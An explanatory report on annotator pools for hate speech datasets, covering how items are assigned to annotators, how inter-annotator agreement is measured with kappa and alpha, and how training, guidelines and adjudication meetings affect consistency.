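# Annotator pools for hate speech labelling: size, assignment, training and diversity

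## How hate speech datasets are labelled and how agreement is measured

A hate speech dataset is a collection of online posts labelled by whether people judged them hateful. Developers use these datasets to train and test classifiers, which are programs that sort new posts automatically. Social scientists use them to study how much hate circulates on a platform and how users respond to it. Hate speech has no universal definition, and people often disagree about whether a post is hateful, so the labels depend on the annotators and their instructions.

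The people who label posts are annotators (some publications say raters or coders), and all the annotators who work on one dataset make up its pool. Dataset builders can choose a few annotators, train them and have them discuss difficult posts, or they can recruit a large crowd online. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 datasets in 36 languages, sets out the usual case for each. Small pools can make labels more consistent, because researchers can teach everyone the same idea of hate speech. Large pools may include a wider range of people, though nothing guarantees it. Testing these claims takes care, because "consistent" has several meanings and the common agreement measures are hard to interpret when hateful posts are rare.

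### From a post to a gold label

Which posts enter a hate speech dataset depends on how its builders search for them. Of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 70 drew on Twitter (now X), and 73 selected posts by keyword or hashtag. A keyword list made up of slurs would miss a tweet that sneers at a religious minority without using one. Other builders collect messages sent to likely targets of abuse (26 datasets) or by particular users (25), and many combine methods. All of these methods tend to raise the share of hateful posts above that of a random sample.

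Once a dataset's builders have collected posts, they need guidelines that tell annotators what to look for and which labels they may choose. In the same survey, 71 datasets used an earlier definition of hate speech, 41 stated their own and 23 reported none. The guidelines can be long. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) turned a platform's own policy into a codebook with decision rules and examples. Thirty-six annotators then applied it, three for each combination of language and country.

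The labels also vary. Some datasets ask only whether a post is hateful. More often, a yes-or-no question comes first and further questions follow, for instance about the target. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from UC Berkeley, in which annotators answer ten graded questions about each comment and also give a yes-or-no judgement. The corpus's builders combine the answers into one scale, from strong counterspeech to genocidal speech, and adjust it for annotators who rate more severely than others.

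The tweet then goes to one or more annotators, who should label it independently. If several people label it, the builders usually reduce their answers to a gold label, a single label that is then treated as correct. Majority vote is the most common method, though some builders settle disputes in other ways or publish every individual label. Finally, the tweet joins either the training data, which a classifier learns from, or the test data, which developers use to score the classifier's output.

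A label can mean different things in a dataset's training and test sets. The TikTok dataset in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) has several labels for each of its 1,200 test items, but only one for each of the 3,800 items in its training pool. A classifier trained on that pool learns from single opinions but is scored on how well it matches the majority.

### Two kinds of pool

A trained pool is a small group that researchers choose and teach to apply their guidelines. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) started with three annotators who had helped develop the classification scheme. About halfway through, a fourth person replaced one of them. The replacement practised on tweets the others had labelled, discussed disagreements with a researcher, and started regular work only after reaching the same reliability as the original three.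 The four annotators labelled 15,692 tweets in total.

Crowdsourcing means recruiting many annotators through an online platform without selecting them by hand. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Sap and colleagues that collected labels for toxicity, a broader category than hate speech, from 641 annotators but covered only 15 posts. Money and time limit the total number of labels, so dataset builders who want many opinions on each post usually have to label fewer posts.

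Some cases fall between crowdsourcing and using a trained pool. The TikTok researchers recruited through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform for paid studies, but their pool was about as small as a trained one. They took on eight people and kept six after a qualification stage.

### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

The meaning of a disagreement between annotators depends on what the dataset's builders asked them to do. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply one definition from the guidelines, whatever their own view, so they would judge whether the sneering tweet meets the stated criteria for hate speech. In descriptive annotation, they would say whether they personally find the tweet hateful, so that the labels record a range of beliefs.

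Under the prescriptive approach, the guidelines should lead every annotator to the same label. If two annotators disagree, somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines didn't cover the case, and the dataset's builders have a problem to fix. Röttger and colleagues call such disagreements "a call to action", and in their experiment annotators agreed much more when given detailed guidelines. A company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind, because the labels should reflect the policy rather than a moderator's opinion of it.

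The descriptive approach does not specify a right answer. If six of ten annotators find a tweet hateful and four do not, the split is the finding, and a gold label of "hateful" would discard the other four judgments. However, some of those four annotators may have read carelessly, and researchers cannot tell a mistake from a considered opinion by the labels alone.

Even in a prescriptive project, annotators can disagree for reasons other than their own mistakes. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and sorted the problems by cause. An annotator may ignore the instructions, the instructions may not settle the case, or the post may lack the information needed to decide, as when a reply makes sense only next to a message that no longer exists. Retraining helps only with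 the first of these. Some answers also depend on personal values, though clearer instructions can reduce this.

Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should choose one approach and state which one they chose. Most had not done so, which in the researchers' view produced data that neither encode one belief consistently nor capture a range of beliefs that can be interpreted. The 23 datasets without a reported definition are also hard to classify, because an outsider cannot tell whether their annotators were applying a rule or giving their own view.

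### How agreement measures work

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators give the same labels to the same posts. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of posts on which two annotators match. It doesn't correct for matches that happen by chance, which are more frequent when one label is very common. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe two annotators who each put 95% of items in one category and 5% in the other. If they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 90.5% of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

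Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 posts as follows.

| | B: hateful | B: not hateful | Total |
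|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not hateful | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 10 + 70 = 80 of the 100 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each calls 20% of the posts hateful. By chance, they would both say "hateful" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 of the posts and both say "not hateful" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. This is much lower than 0.80, but it is consistent with the table, where both annotators chose "hateful" for only 10 of the 30 posts that at least one of them called hateful.

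The rarer hateful posts are, the more agreement is expected by chance, and the less agreement beyond chance is possible. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), a study of posts from Myanmar, gives an extreme case in which a batch of 100 posts contains one hateful post. One annotator finds it, and the other labels every post "not hateful". They agree on 99% of the posts, but the agreement expected by chance is also 99%, so kappa is 0.

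The same effect appears when the annotators' skill stays fixed. Two annotators might each recognise 90% of hateful posts, wrongly flag 5% of the others, and make their mistakes independently. If half the posts are hateful, they agree on 86% of them and kappa is 0.72. If 5% are hateful, they agree on 90% and kappa drops to 0.41. Two datasets can therefore have very different kappas because one team searched for slurs and the other sampled at random. For this reason some researchers publish the raw percentage agreement alongside kappa, as in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), where the annotators are language models. A low kappa on rare hate still matters, because a batch with one hateful post gives almost no evidence about whether annotators can recognise hate, and the high percentage hides that.

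Cohen's kappa works for exactly two annotators. For larger groups, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which is based on the share of annotator pairs that agree. If three people label a post and two of them call it hateful, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement on that post is 0.33. The average over all posts is the observed agreement. Fleiss' kappa calculates expected agreement from each category's share of all labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own shares. Every post must have the same number of labels, but they need not come from the same people.

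Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend it as a general standard because it works for any number of annotators, can be calculated with missing labels and can count a near miss on a graded scale as a small disagreement. In their example, five people rated newspaper articles on a four-step scale, and alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the steps into account but 0.48 when it treated every mismatch as equally bad. An alpha from a severity scale is therefore not comparable with one from a yes-or-no question.

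For two annotators and unordered labels, alpha approaches Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the two annotators' labels (Hayes and Krippendorff; Artstein and Poesio). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, equates alpha with Cohen's kappa instead, but the difference is usually small. In the worked example above, alpha is 0.378.

There is no accepted threshold for a good agreement score. Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" are widely used, but James notes that their cut-offs are not generally accepted. A single score also averages over very different posts. In the TikTok dataset, alpha was 0.57 to 0.59 on whether an item referred to the topic and 0.43 to 0.49 on its valence, meaning how favourable or hostile it was. Pairs of annotators agreed 56 to 69% of the time on contested topics and over 90% of the time on clear ones.

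### Three things "consistency" can mean

All the measures so far compare labels from different annotators. Hayes and Krippendorff call this kind of agreement reproducibility. They distinguish it from stability, which is an annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels, and accuracy, which is agreement with an existing standard.

Researchers seldom check whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported this. An annotation worker interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said of such checks, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowd workers label 50 items for offensive language, then label them again two weeks later. Workers repeated their own label 74.4% of the time and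 agreed with each other 68.3% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore come from individuals changing their answers. The researchers chose items already known for disagreement, so labels for ordinary posts would probably be more stable.

Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped that the two figures together would explain disagreements. Annotators who repeat their own answers but differ from each other presumably hold different views, while those who change their answers are more likely to be facing an unclear post. The experiment did not support this: when two experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, the groups did not differ significantly in either kind of agreement. The experts agreed with each other only weakly on the offensive-language items, with a kappa of 0.26.

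To measure accuracy, researchers need labels they already trust, usually an expert's labels for a small part of the data. In the moderation study with 36 annotators, researchers hid four known positive examples in each batch, two hateful and two from other categories, and sent the whole batch back if the annotator missed any. This catches annotators who overlook hate, but not those who label too much as hateful, since they would still pass. Such checks also depend on the quality of the trusted labels, and two of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that an unrepresentative set will repeatedly miss the same errors.

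None of the three shows that the definition behind the labels is the right one. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had annotators relabel existing datasets under a new definition. The French annotators agreed well with each other, with an alpha of 0.74, but their labels matched the original ones poorly, apparently because the original datasets were built on a narrower idea of hate speech. More agreement within either group would not show which definition is better. A stable annotator can repeat the same misreading for weeks, and an expert's gold labels reflect the expert's own definition. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to witnesses who may give the same account of an event because they share a prejudice.

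## How items are divided among annotators

After collecting posts and recruiting annotators, dataset builders must decide who labels what. Three numbers describe that decision: the number of items (posts, comments or messages), N; the number of people in the pool, P; and the number of annotators per item, K. The total number of labels is N × K, so ten thousand posts with three annotators each need 30,000 labels. At a fixed price per label, these cost the same whether ten people do the work or a thousand. But pool size affects how easily researchers can compare annotators, because the comparison relies on posts that the annotators have both labelled, and in a large pool any two people usually share very few.

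### Assignment patterns

Assigning one annotator to each item requires the fewest labels, so 10,000 posts need only 10,000. Builders cannot calculate inter-annotator agreement, because no post has two labels. They can still check whether some annotators choose "hateful" more often than others, provided that each person received a random share of the posts. But they cannot tell which labels are doubtful, and one person's mistake becomes the gold label. Some builders, including those of the TikTok dataset, accept this for training data. In other projects, a second annotator would have nothing to label. Wang and colleagues give the example of datasets whose annotators write the hateful sentences themselves.

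Under full crossing, every annotator labels every item, so K equals P. This gives the most information about the annotators. Any two have labelled the same posts, so if one chooses "hateful" twice as often as the other, the difference must come from the annotators, not the posts. Researchers can calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair. They can also remove a careless annotator and still have an equal number of labels on each post. However, labelling costs rise with each added annotator. For 10,000 posts, ten annotators would produce 100,000 labels, and a thousand would produce ten million.

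Subsetting avoids that problem by giving each post to only some of the pool. In the simplest version, the builders draw K people at random for each post. N posts then need N × K labels however large the pool is, and each person labels fewer posts as the pool grows. Researchers can still calculate Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. How much the builders can learn about an individual annotator depends on how many of that person's posts others also label.

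A fixed batch is a set of posts, perhaps 20, in which the same K people label every post. It costs no more than random subsets and suits crowdsourcing platforms, where a worker can take one batch as a single paid task. Researchers can compare annotators on all 20 posts within a batch, but they can't compare annotators across batches, because no post goes to both groups. If three people flag nine of their 20 posts and another three flag four, the first group may be stricter or may have received more hateful posts. In simulations for *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that batches also increase the number of labels needed to compare two models reliably.

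Builders can also mix single and multiple labels. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024) describes EffiARA, a design in which each annotator labels some items alone and shares others with four colleagues. Suppose six people have time for 1,000 labels each. If two people label every item, the team covers 3,000 items. If each person instead shares 100 items with each of four colleagues and labels the other 600 alone, the team covers 4,800 items and can still measure agreement on 1,200 of them. (EffiARA also measures annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels, which would take a little more time.) The other 3,600 items have only one label each, but the shared items give the builders some idea of how reliable each annotator is. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) presents a software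 tool that calculates how many annotators, how much time or how many items a project needs from the other quantities, and then distributes the items.

### What dataset builders do in practice

Full crossing was the most common pattern in the survey by Wang and colleagues, used for 47 of the 135 datasets. Those pools were small, with at most seven annotators on any one item, so full crossing in this field usually means that a handful of people read everything.

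Another 29 datasets had a selected pool and used subsetting, and 29 involved crowdsourcing. The lists in Wang and colleagues' appendix show no overlap between the two groups. Wang and colleagues describe crowdsourcing as a special case of subsetting, so in that wider sense 58 datasets used subsetting, more than used full crossing.

Thirteen datasets had a single annotator per item at some stage, according to the survey's main text (the appendix lists 14). The assignment was unreported or unclear for 23 others. The appendix counts add up to more than 135 because some datasets combine patterns, such as one annotator for part of the data and several for the rest.

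Among the 29 datasets with a selected pool and subsetting, pools ranged from three to 50 people. Most of these datasets had two annotators per item, and some had up to five. When two annotators disagree, there is no majority, so the builders need a third person, a discussion or some other rule to reach a gold label.

Crowdsourced datasets usually have about three annotators per item rather than two, with the label decided by majority vote, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers English hate speech datasets. The survey found no other established practice for crowdsourcing. Pandita and colleagues note that three to five labels per item is also the norm in AI evaluation data more generally.

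### How many items two annotators share

If three randomly chosen annotators label each of 10,000 posts, each person labels an average of 3,000 posts in a pool of ten and 30 in a pool of 1,000.

The number of posts that two particular people share follows from the chance that both of them are among the K annotators of a given post. The chance that one of them is chosen is K/P. If so, K − 1 places remain for the other P − 1 people, so the other person's chance is (K − 1)/(P − 1). Over N posts, the expected number of shared posts is therefore:

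shared posts = N × K(K − 1) / (P(P − 1))

In the pool of ten, two annotators share on average 10,000 × 6 / 90, or about 667 posts. In the pool of 1,000, they share 10,000 × 6 / 999,000, or about 0.06, so most pairs never label the same post. Wang and colleagues' pools range from three to 50 people. With 10,000 posts and two annotators per post, two members of a three-person pool share about 3,333 posts, while two members of a 50-person pool share about eight.

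With three labels per post, 10,000 posts give 30,000 pairs of labels to compare, whatever the size of the pool. These are spread over 45 possible pairs of people in a pool of ten annotators, and over 499,500 in a pool of 1,000. Fixed batches concentrate the comparisons in fewer pairs of people. If 1,500 people work in groups of three on batches of 20 posts, each person shares 20 posts with two others and none with the remaining 1,497.

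The spread makes little difference to an overall agreement score, because the 30,000 pairs are enough to estimate how far annotators agree in general. It matters when researchers want to assess a particular annotator. Suppose that 20% of the posts are hateful and that an annotator in the large pool flags nine of 30. An average annotator would flag about six, but a random set of 30 could easily contain anywhere from two to ten hateful posts, so this annotator may be strict or may have received an unusual set. In a random set of 3,000, the share of hateful posts would rarely fall outside 18.5 to 21.5%, so an annotator who flagged 30% would stand out.

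It is even harder to tell strictness from carelessness. A strict annotator applies a lower threshold for hate consistently, so their disagreements with colleagues all go one way, while a careless annotator makes mistakes in both directions. For example, a strict annotator might flag every post that others consider hateful and also 10% of the posts that others consider harmless. A careless annotator who reads four in five posts properly and flips a coin on the rest gets 10% of each kind wrong. Both wrongly flag the same share of harmless posts, and they differ only in the hateful posts that the careless one misses.

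In the pool of ten, each annotator would see about 600 hateful posts. The careless one would miss about 60 of them and the strict one none, so researchers could easily tell them apart. In the pool of 1,000, each would see about six, and the careless annotator would have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing none, in which case the labels would give no sign of the carelessness. This calculation also assumes that researchers know which posts are hateful. In practice, they have two other annotators' opinions on each post, and they usually know just as little about those annotators.

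Builders would normally discard a careless annotator's labels, but a strict annotator's labels call for different treatment. In a descriptive project, they are the kind of evidence the builders set out to collect. If the project is prescriptive, the builders may need to tell the annotator that the guidelines set a higher threshold for hate speech.

### Four real designs

Four datasets show how far these choices can differ, though two of them cover toxicity or the safety of chatbot replies rather than hate speech.

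For *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,901 short test cases for hate speech classifiers, each with a label they considered clear. They then trained ten annotators to check those labels. Each annotator received roughly 2,000 cases at random, and every case went to five annotators. The researchers dropped any case on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label.

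A much larger crowd labelled the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, aimed for four annotators per comment. Each worker received 20 comments from the main collection and six from a small reference set chosen to cover the corpus's whole scale. The six came from different levels of that scale, so no worker saw only mild or only extreme comments.

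The reference comments also linked all the workers into one network. Two workers who never labelled the same comment might each have shared comments with a third, and a statistical model can use such chains to estimate how severely each worker rates and how hateful each comment is. Kennedy and colleagues corrected the scores for severity and removed workers whose answers fitted the model poorly. Asking ten questions about each comment helped with the estimates, since a worker who labelled 26 comments gave up to 260 answers.

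The published labels are less evenly spread than planned. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, count 135,556 labels from 8,472 annotators on 39,565 posts, an average of 3.4 per post. The standard deviation is 27, so a few posts must have very many labels, as the reference comments would. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, kept only items with at least four labels, which left 5,990 items and about 67,000 labels. The other 33,575 posts therefore average about two labels each. Removing poor workers probably explains much of the shortfall, because in a sparse design nobody replaces the labels that are lost.

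For the Stanford toxicity dataset, described in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. They used a batch design, in which each participant rated a set of 20 comments and the same people rated all the comments in a set. To make up for lost workers, they kept recruiting until every comment had five ratings from people who passed their checks. The 17,280 participants gave 538,100 ratings, or about 26,900 sets, so some must have completed more than one set.

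Participants in that study earned $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes and included 20 ratings and questions about themselves. Payments came to five cents per rating and about $27,000 for the whole dataset, excluding platform fees and pilot studies.

DICES-350 is a rare case of a large pool in which every annotator labelled every item. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Each answered 16 questions about every conversation, some of them on hatred against individuals or groups. The researchers later removed 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who gave every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. At three ratings per conversation, the original 43,050 ratings could have covered 14,350 conversations, and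 Aroyo and colleagues list the small number of conversations among the dataset's limitations.

| Dataset | Assignment | Pool | Items | Annotators per item | Items per annotator | Items two annotators share, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Random subsets | 10, trained | 3,901 | 5 | about 1,950 | 867 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Crowd sets with shared reference comments | 8,472 | 39,565 | 3.4 on average | 16 | about 0.4 |
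| Stanford toxicity | Batches of 20 | 17,280 | 107,620 | 5 | about 31 | 0.007 |
| DICES-350 | Full crossing | 123 | 350 | 123 | 350 | 350 |

The last column is calculated from the published totals and, for Measuring Hate Speech, also from the standard deviation that Giorgi and colleagues report. The reference comments in that corpus raised the average number of posts shared by two annotators to about 90 times what it would have been if the labels had been spread evenly over the posts, which is about 0.005. The average for the toxicity dataset combines pairs who rated the same batch and share 20 comments with other pairs, nearly all of whom share none.

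Overlap depends on the number of labels per item as well as the size of the pool. In DICES-990, a companion dataset by Aroyo and colleagues, 173 people in India and the United States each rated some of 990 conversations, and every conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. With random assignment, two of these people would share well over 100 conversations, far more than two members of the 50-person pool described earlier. A large pool can therefore support close comparison of individuals if the builders pay for many labels per item.

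### Uneven workloads

This arithmetic assumes that annotators do similar amounts of work. Dataset builders can arrange that in a trained pool, but workers on a crowdsourcing platform often choose how many tasks to take, and a few may take a great many.

The HateXplain dataset contains 20,148 posts, each labelled by three people from a pool of 253. An equal split would have given each person about 239 posts. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) found in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* that one annotator had contributed to the final label of 5,730 posts, or 28% of the dataset. This was about 3,000 more than the next most active annotator and 24 times an equal share.

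The labels are therefore less varied than a pool of 253 annotators suggests. If everyone had labelled the same amount, two labels picked at random would have come from the same person about once in 253 draws. Because one person supplied at least 9.5% of all labels, the figure is at least once in 82, even if everyone else labelled equal amounts. If that annotator misunderstood the guidelines, the mistake could affect more than a quarter of the posts.

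An annotator who labels far more posts than the others makes it easier to compare annotators. With equal workloads, two HateXplain annotators would share about two posts. The most active one shares about 45 with each colleague on average, which is enough for at least a rough check on many of them, but this check measures everyone against one person's standard.

Work can be divided just as unevenly among volunteers. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) reports on 170 people who labelled Icelandic blog comments for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and other qualities. They gave 113.7 labels each on average, but the median was 27.5, so the less active half can have supplied at most 12% of the labels. Participation also fell for tasks later in the sequence, so some questions had fewer answers than others. The researchers suggest showing the tasks in random order, which would even out the answers per question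 but not the work per person.

Some items can also receive far more labels than others. Arhin and colleagues found that comments in a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops tools against online abuse, had between three and 4,936 annotators each. A comment's toxicity score is the share of its annotators who called it toxic, so one person's change of mind moves the score by a third when there are three annotators, but by only 0.0002 when there are 4,936. Two comments can therefore have the same score of 0.67 based on very different amounts of evidence, and a user who sees only the scores cannot tell which has more.

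## How training, guidelines and discussion make annotators consistent

Wang and colleagues argue that small pools can make labels more consistent, but they did not compare agreement in small and large pools. Their survey therefore cannot show whether annotators in small pools agree more because there are fewer of them, or whether training, guidelines and discussion would work just as well in a larger pool.

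### The working parts of a trained pool

Dataset builders start by choosing annotators with relevant knowledge. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, some researchers label the posts themselves, while others recruit staff from organisations that deal with the kind of hate in question or graduates in a related subject. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, recruited and trained native speakers because its builders found no suitable annotators on the usual crowdsourcing platforms. It put one native speaker per language in charge of quality.

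To build GAHD, a German dataset, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, 2024) recruited six students and a postdoctoral researcher for 30 hours each. The seven annotators wrote sentences meant to fool a classifier and checked one another's labels. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (*HATEMOJI*, 2021) used a similar method for hate expressed with emoji. They hired ten annotators and a supervising expert, all of whom had worked on hate speech projects before. Groups like these may agree more than a random sample of the public even before training, because their members have similar education or experience.

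The GAHD annotators attended a 90-minute briefing in which the researchers presented their definition of hate speech and the group discussed it. The definition covered only marginalised groups, including poor people, whom many other definitions leave out. The researchers also asked the annotators to write examples that were clearly hateful or clearly not, which probably raised agreement by itself.

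In a trial round, annotators label a small set of posts and then get feedback. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), students labelling Reddit comments practised on two batches of five English discussion threads, with a meeting after each batch. They then labelled comments in Arabic, German, Spanish or Turkish, so they had to apply what they had learned to another language. In the Myanmar project described in *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*, researchers put annotators in pairs and gave both partners the same posts, because they doubted that a single remote training session would be enough. Average agreement within pairs rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round. The project had no untrained comparison group, and percentage agreement also rises when a batch contains fewer hateful posts, so training may not account for the whole increase.

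Once the main work begins, annotators and researchers hold moderation meetings to discuss disagreements and settle cases that the guidelines did not foresee. Kirk and colleagues held one every morning for three weeks to give feedback and announce changes to the guidelines. The GAHD team reviewed its work after each of four rounds and gave feedback through online meetings and a group chat when necessary. In the first round, annotators disagreed on 208 of about 2,200 examples, mostly because of three gaps in the guidelines:

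- Some annotators counted all migrants as a protected group, including French and American ones. The new rule covered only migrant groups with a history of discrimination in German-speaking countries.
- Some examples quoted hate speech without showing whether the writer approved of it. The researchers asked annotators to include a hint of the writer's view.
- Some examples called for violence against an unnamed group. The new rule counted these as hate speech if the wording indicated that the group was a marginalised one.

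An expert then reviewed the first-round labels and adjusted them to the new rules. Without this step, the dataset would have contained labels made under two definitions.

Cohen's kappa was 0.83 in the first round and 0.99 for the 138 new examples that annotators wrote in the second. Goldzycher and colleagues attribute the high second score to the large number of clear-cut examples, though the new rules may also have helped. Feedback did not prevent all errors in the third round. Annotators marked 87 newspaper sentences as hate speech, and an expert rejected 40 of those labels. All 40 came from one person, who had mainly flagged attacks on unprotected groups and sentences that reported hate without endorsing it, even though the team had clarified similar points two rounds earlier.

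The last step is adjudication, in which somebody settles the disputed labels. In GAHD, one of the researchers decided whenever two annotators disagreed. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 48 datasets used a simple majority, 27 brought in people from outside the original pool, nine discarded the disputed posts and eight settled disputes in meetings. Discarding posts raises agreement on the rest, but it removes the difficult cases that a classifier will have to label in use.

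Kirk and colleagues also used adjudication to tell bad items from bad labels. For a separate test set, three annotators labelled 3,930 short statements. The researchers reviewed the 289 that had caused disagreement or that an annotator had marked as unrealistic, and interviewed the annotators individually. They concluded that 119 statements were ambiguous or unrealistic, replaced them and sent the new ones out for labelling. The final set had a Randolph's kappa of 0.85. This version of kappa assumes that two people choosing between two labels would agree half the time by chance, so 0.85 corresponds to 92.5% agreement. Because the researchers had removed the unclear cases, the score would overstate how well the same three people agree on ordinary posts.

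Few datasets report going through all these steps. Wang and colleagues counted the following measures, and some datasets used more than one.

| Quality control measure | Datasets (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Selecting crowd workers by approval rate, location or similar data | 10 |
| Onboarding training | 13 |
| Tests of annotators, such as hidden checks | 12 |
| Moderation meetings | 24 |
| Moderation meetings that led to revised guidelines | 10 |
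| Outside experts checking a sample of labels | 10 |
| None reported, or unclear | 69 |

Annotators for some of the 69 may have received training that was not reported, but for about half of the datasets, a reader cannot tell whether low agreement reflects difficult posts or unprepared annotators.

### Persuasion and deference in meetings

In a meeting, an annotator may agree to change a label because they are persuaded that the guidelines support a different one, or because they defer to the majority, to a confident colleague or to the researcher who pays them. Only an annotator who was persuaded is likely to judge the next similar post differently.

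Some deference is appropriate in prescriptive annotation. The researchers decide what counts as hate speech in their dataset, so a GAHD annotator who thought French migrants should count as a protected group had to accept the team's rule. Deference is a problem on matters the researchers have not decided, such as what a slang term means, because the person who gives way may be the only one in the group who knows the term. In descriptive annotation, any pressure to agree destroys the information the researchers want to collect.

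*On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a procedure that partly protects against this. Annotators first labelled each recording independently. Each then reviewed the majority labels alone and flagged any they disagreed with. The group then met, and whoever had flagged a recording explained why. Annotators usually reached a consensus, but they could record "No consensus". This lets a lone dissenter speak before anyone argues back. However, everyone sees the majority label before deciding whether to object, and that label becomes final if nobody does, so a hesitant annotator can defer by staying silent.

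Schouten and colleagues sorted annotators' disagreements by cause to find out how much disagreement was real. Annotators had written down what each toxic comment implied and answered questions about it, such as whom it concerned. The researchers examined the remaining disagreements on 47 English comments that three experts had agreed had a toxic implication. Some disagreements were mistakes. In others, two different answers were correct, as when a comment on the earthquakes in Turkey both described harm to Turkish people and criticised their president. Others came from defensible but incompatible readings, or followed automatically from an earlier disagreement. A few fitted none of these categories.

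The three experts originally gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and compatible answers were counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from defensible differences in interpretation. But the sample favours agreement because it left out every comment on which the experts had disagreed about the first four questions. The experts also corrected their answers while looking at one another's. An annotator who sees that two colleagues chose differently may call their own answer a mistake when it was a reasonable minority view.

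*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists causes of disagreement similar to those that Harvey and colleagues found, and adds randomness. Revising the guidelines can fix unclear task descriptions. When a meeting removes disagreements caused by differences between annotators or by ambiguous text, it is more likely that some annotators deferred to others.

Researchers could test for deference by having annotators label new posts privately before and after a meeting. If the meeting persuaded people, they should agree more on the new posts afterwards. Annotators could also relabel the disputed posts a few weeks later, since those who had only given way might return to their original answers.

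### Guidelines without training or meetings

Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment in which annotators had written instructions but no meetings. They recruited 60 adults in the UK through the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, with ten men and ten women in each. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful, in the same order. The tweets came from an earlier dataset, where three annotators had split two to one on each tweet, and the majority had chosen "hateful" for half of the tweets. The researchers used disputed tweets and mixed groups to encourage disagreement.

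| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Ignore your personal feelings; link to detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

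With detailed guidelines, the share of annotator pairs who disagreed about a tweet fell from 26% to 6%. The control group had only a short definition, which said that hate speech must be abusive and must target a protected group or its members, but left annotators to decide what counts as abusive. These annotators agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their own opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with only a short definition tend to fall back on their own views.

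The higher kappa comes from higher observed agreement, not from how often each group chose "hateful". Solving the kappa formula for expected agreement gives about 0.67 for the descriptive group, 0.71 for the prescriptive group and 0.68 for the control group, so agreement by chance was nearly the same in all three.

Since every group had 20 members, pool size cannot explain the difference either. Twenty is nearly three times the largest number of annotators per item in the fully crossed datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed. The published procedure includes no training session, trial round or discussion, so crowd workers with a link to good guidelines can be very consistent without these steps.

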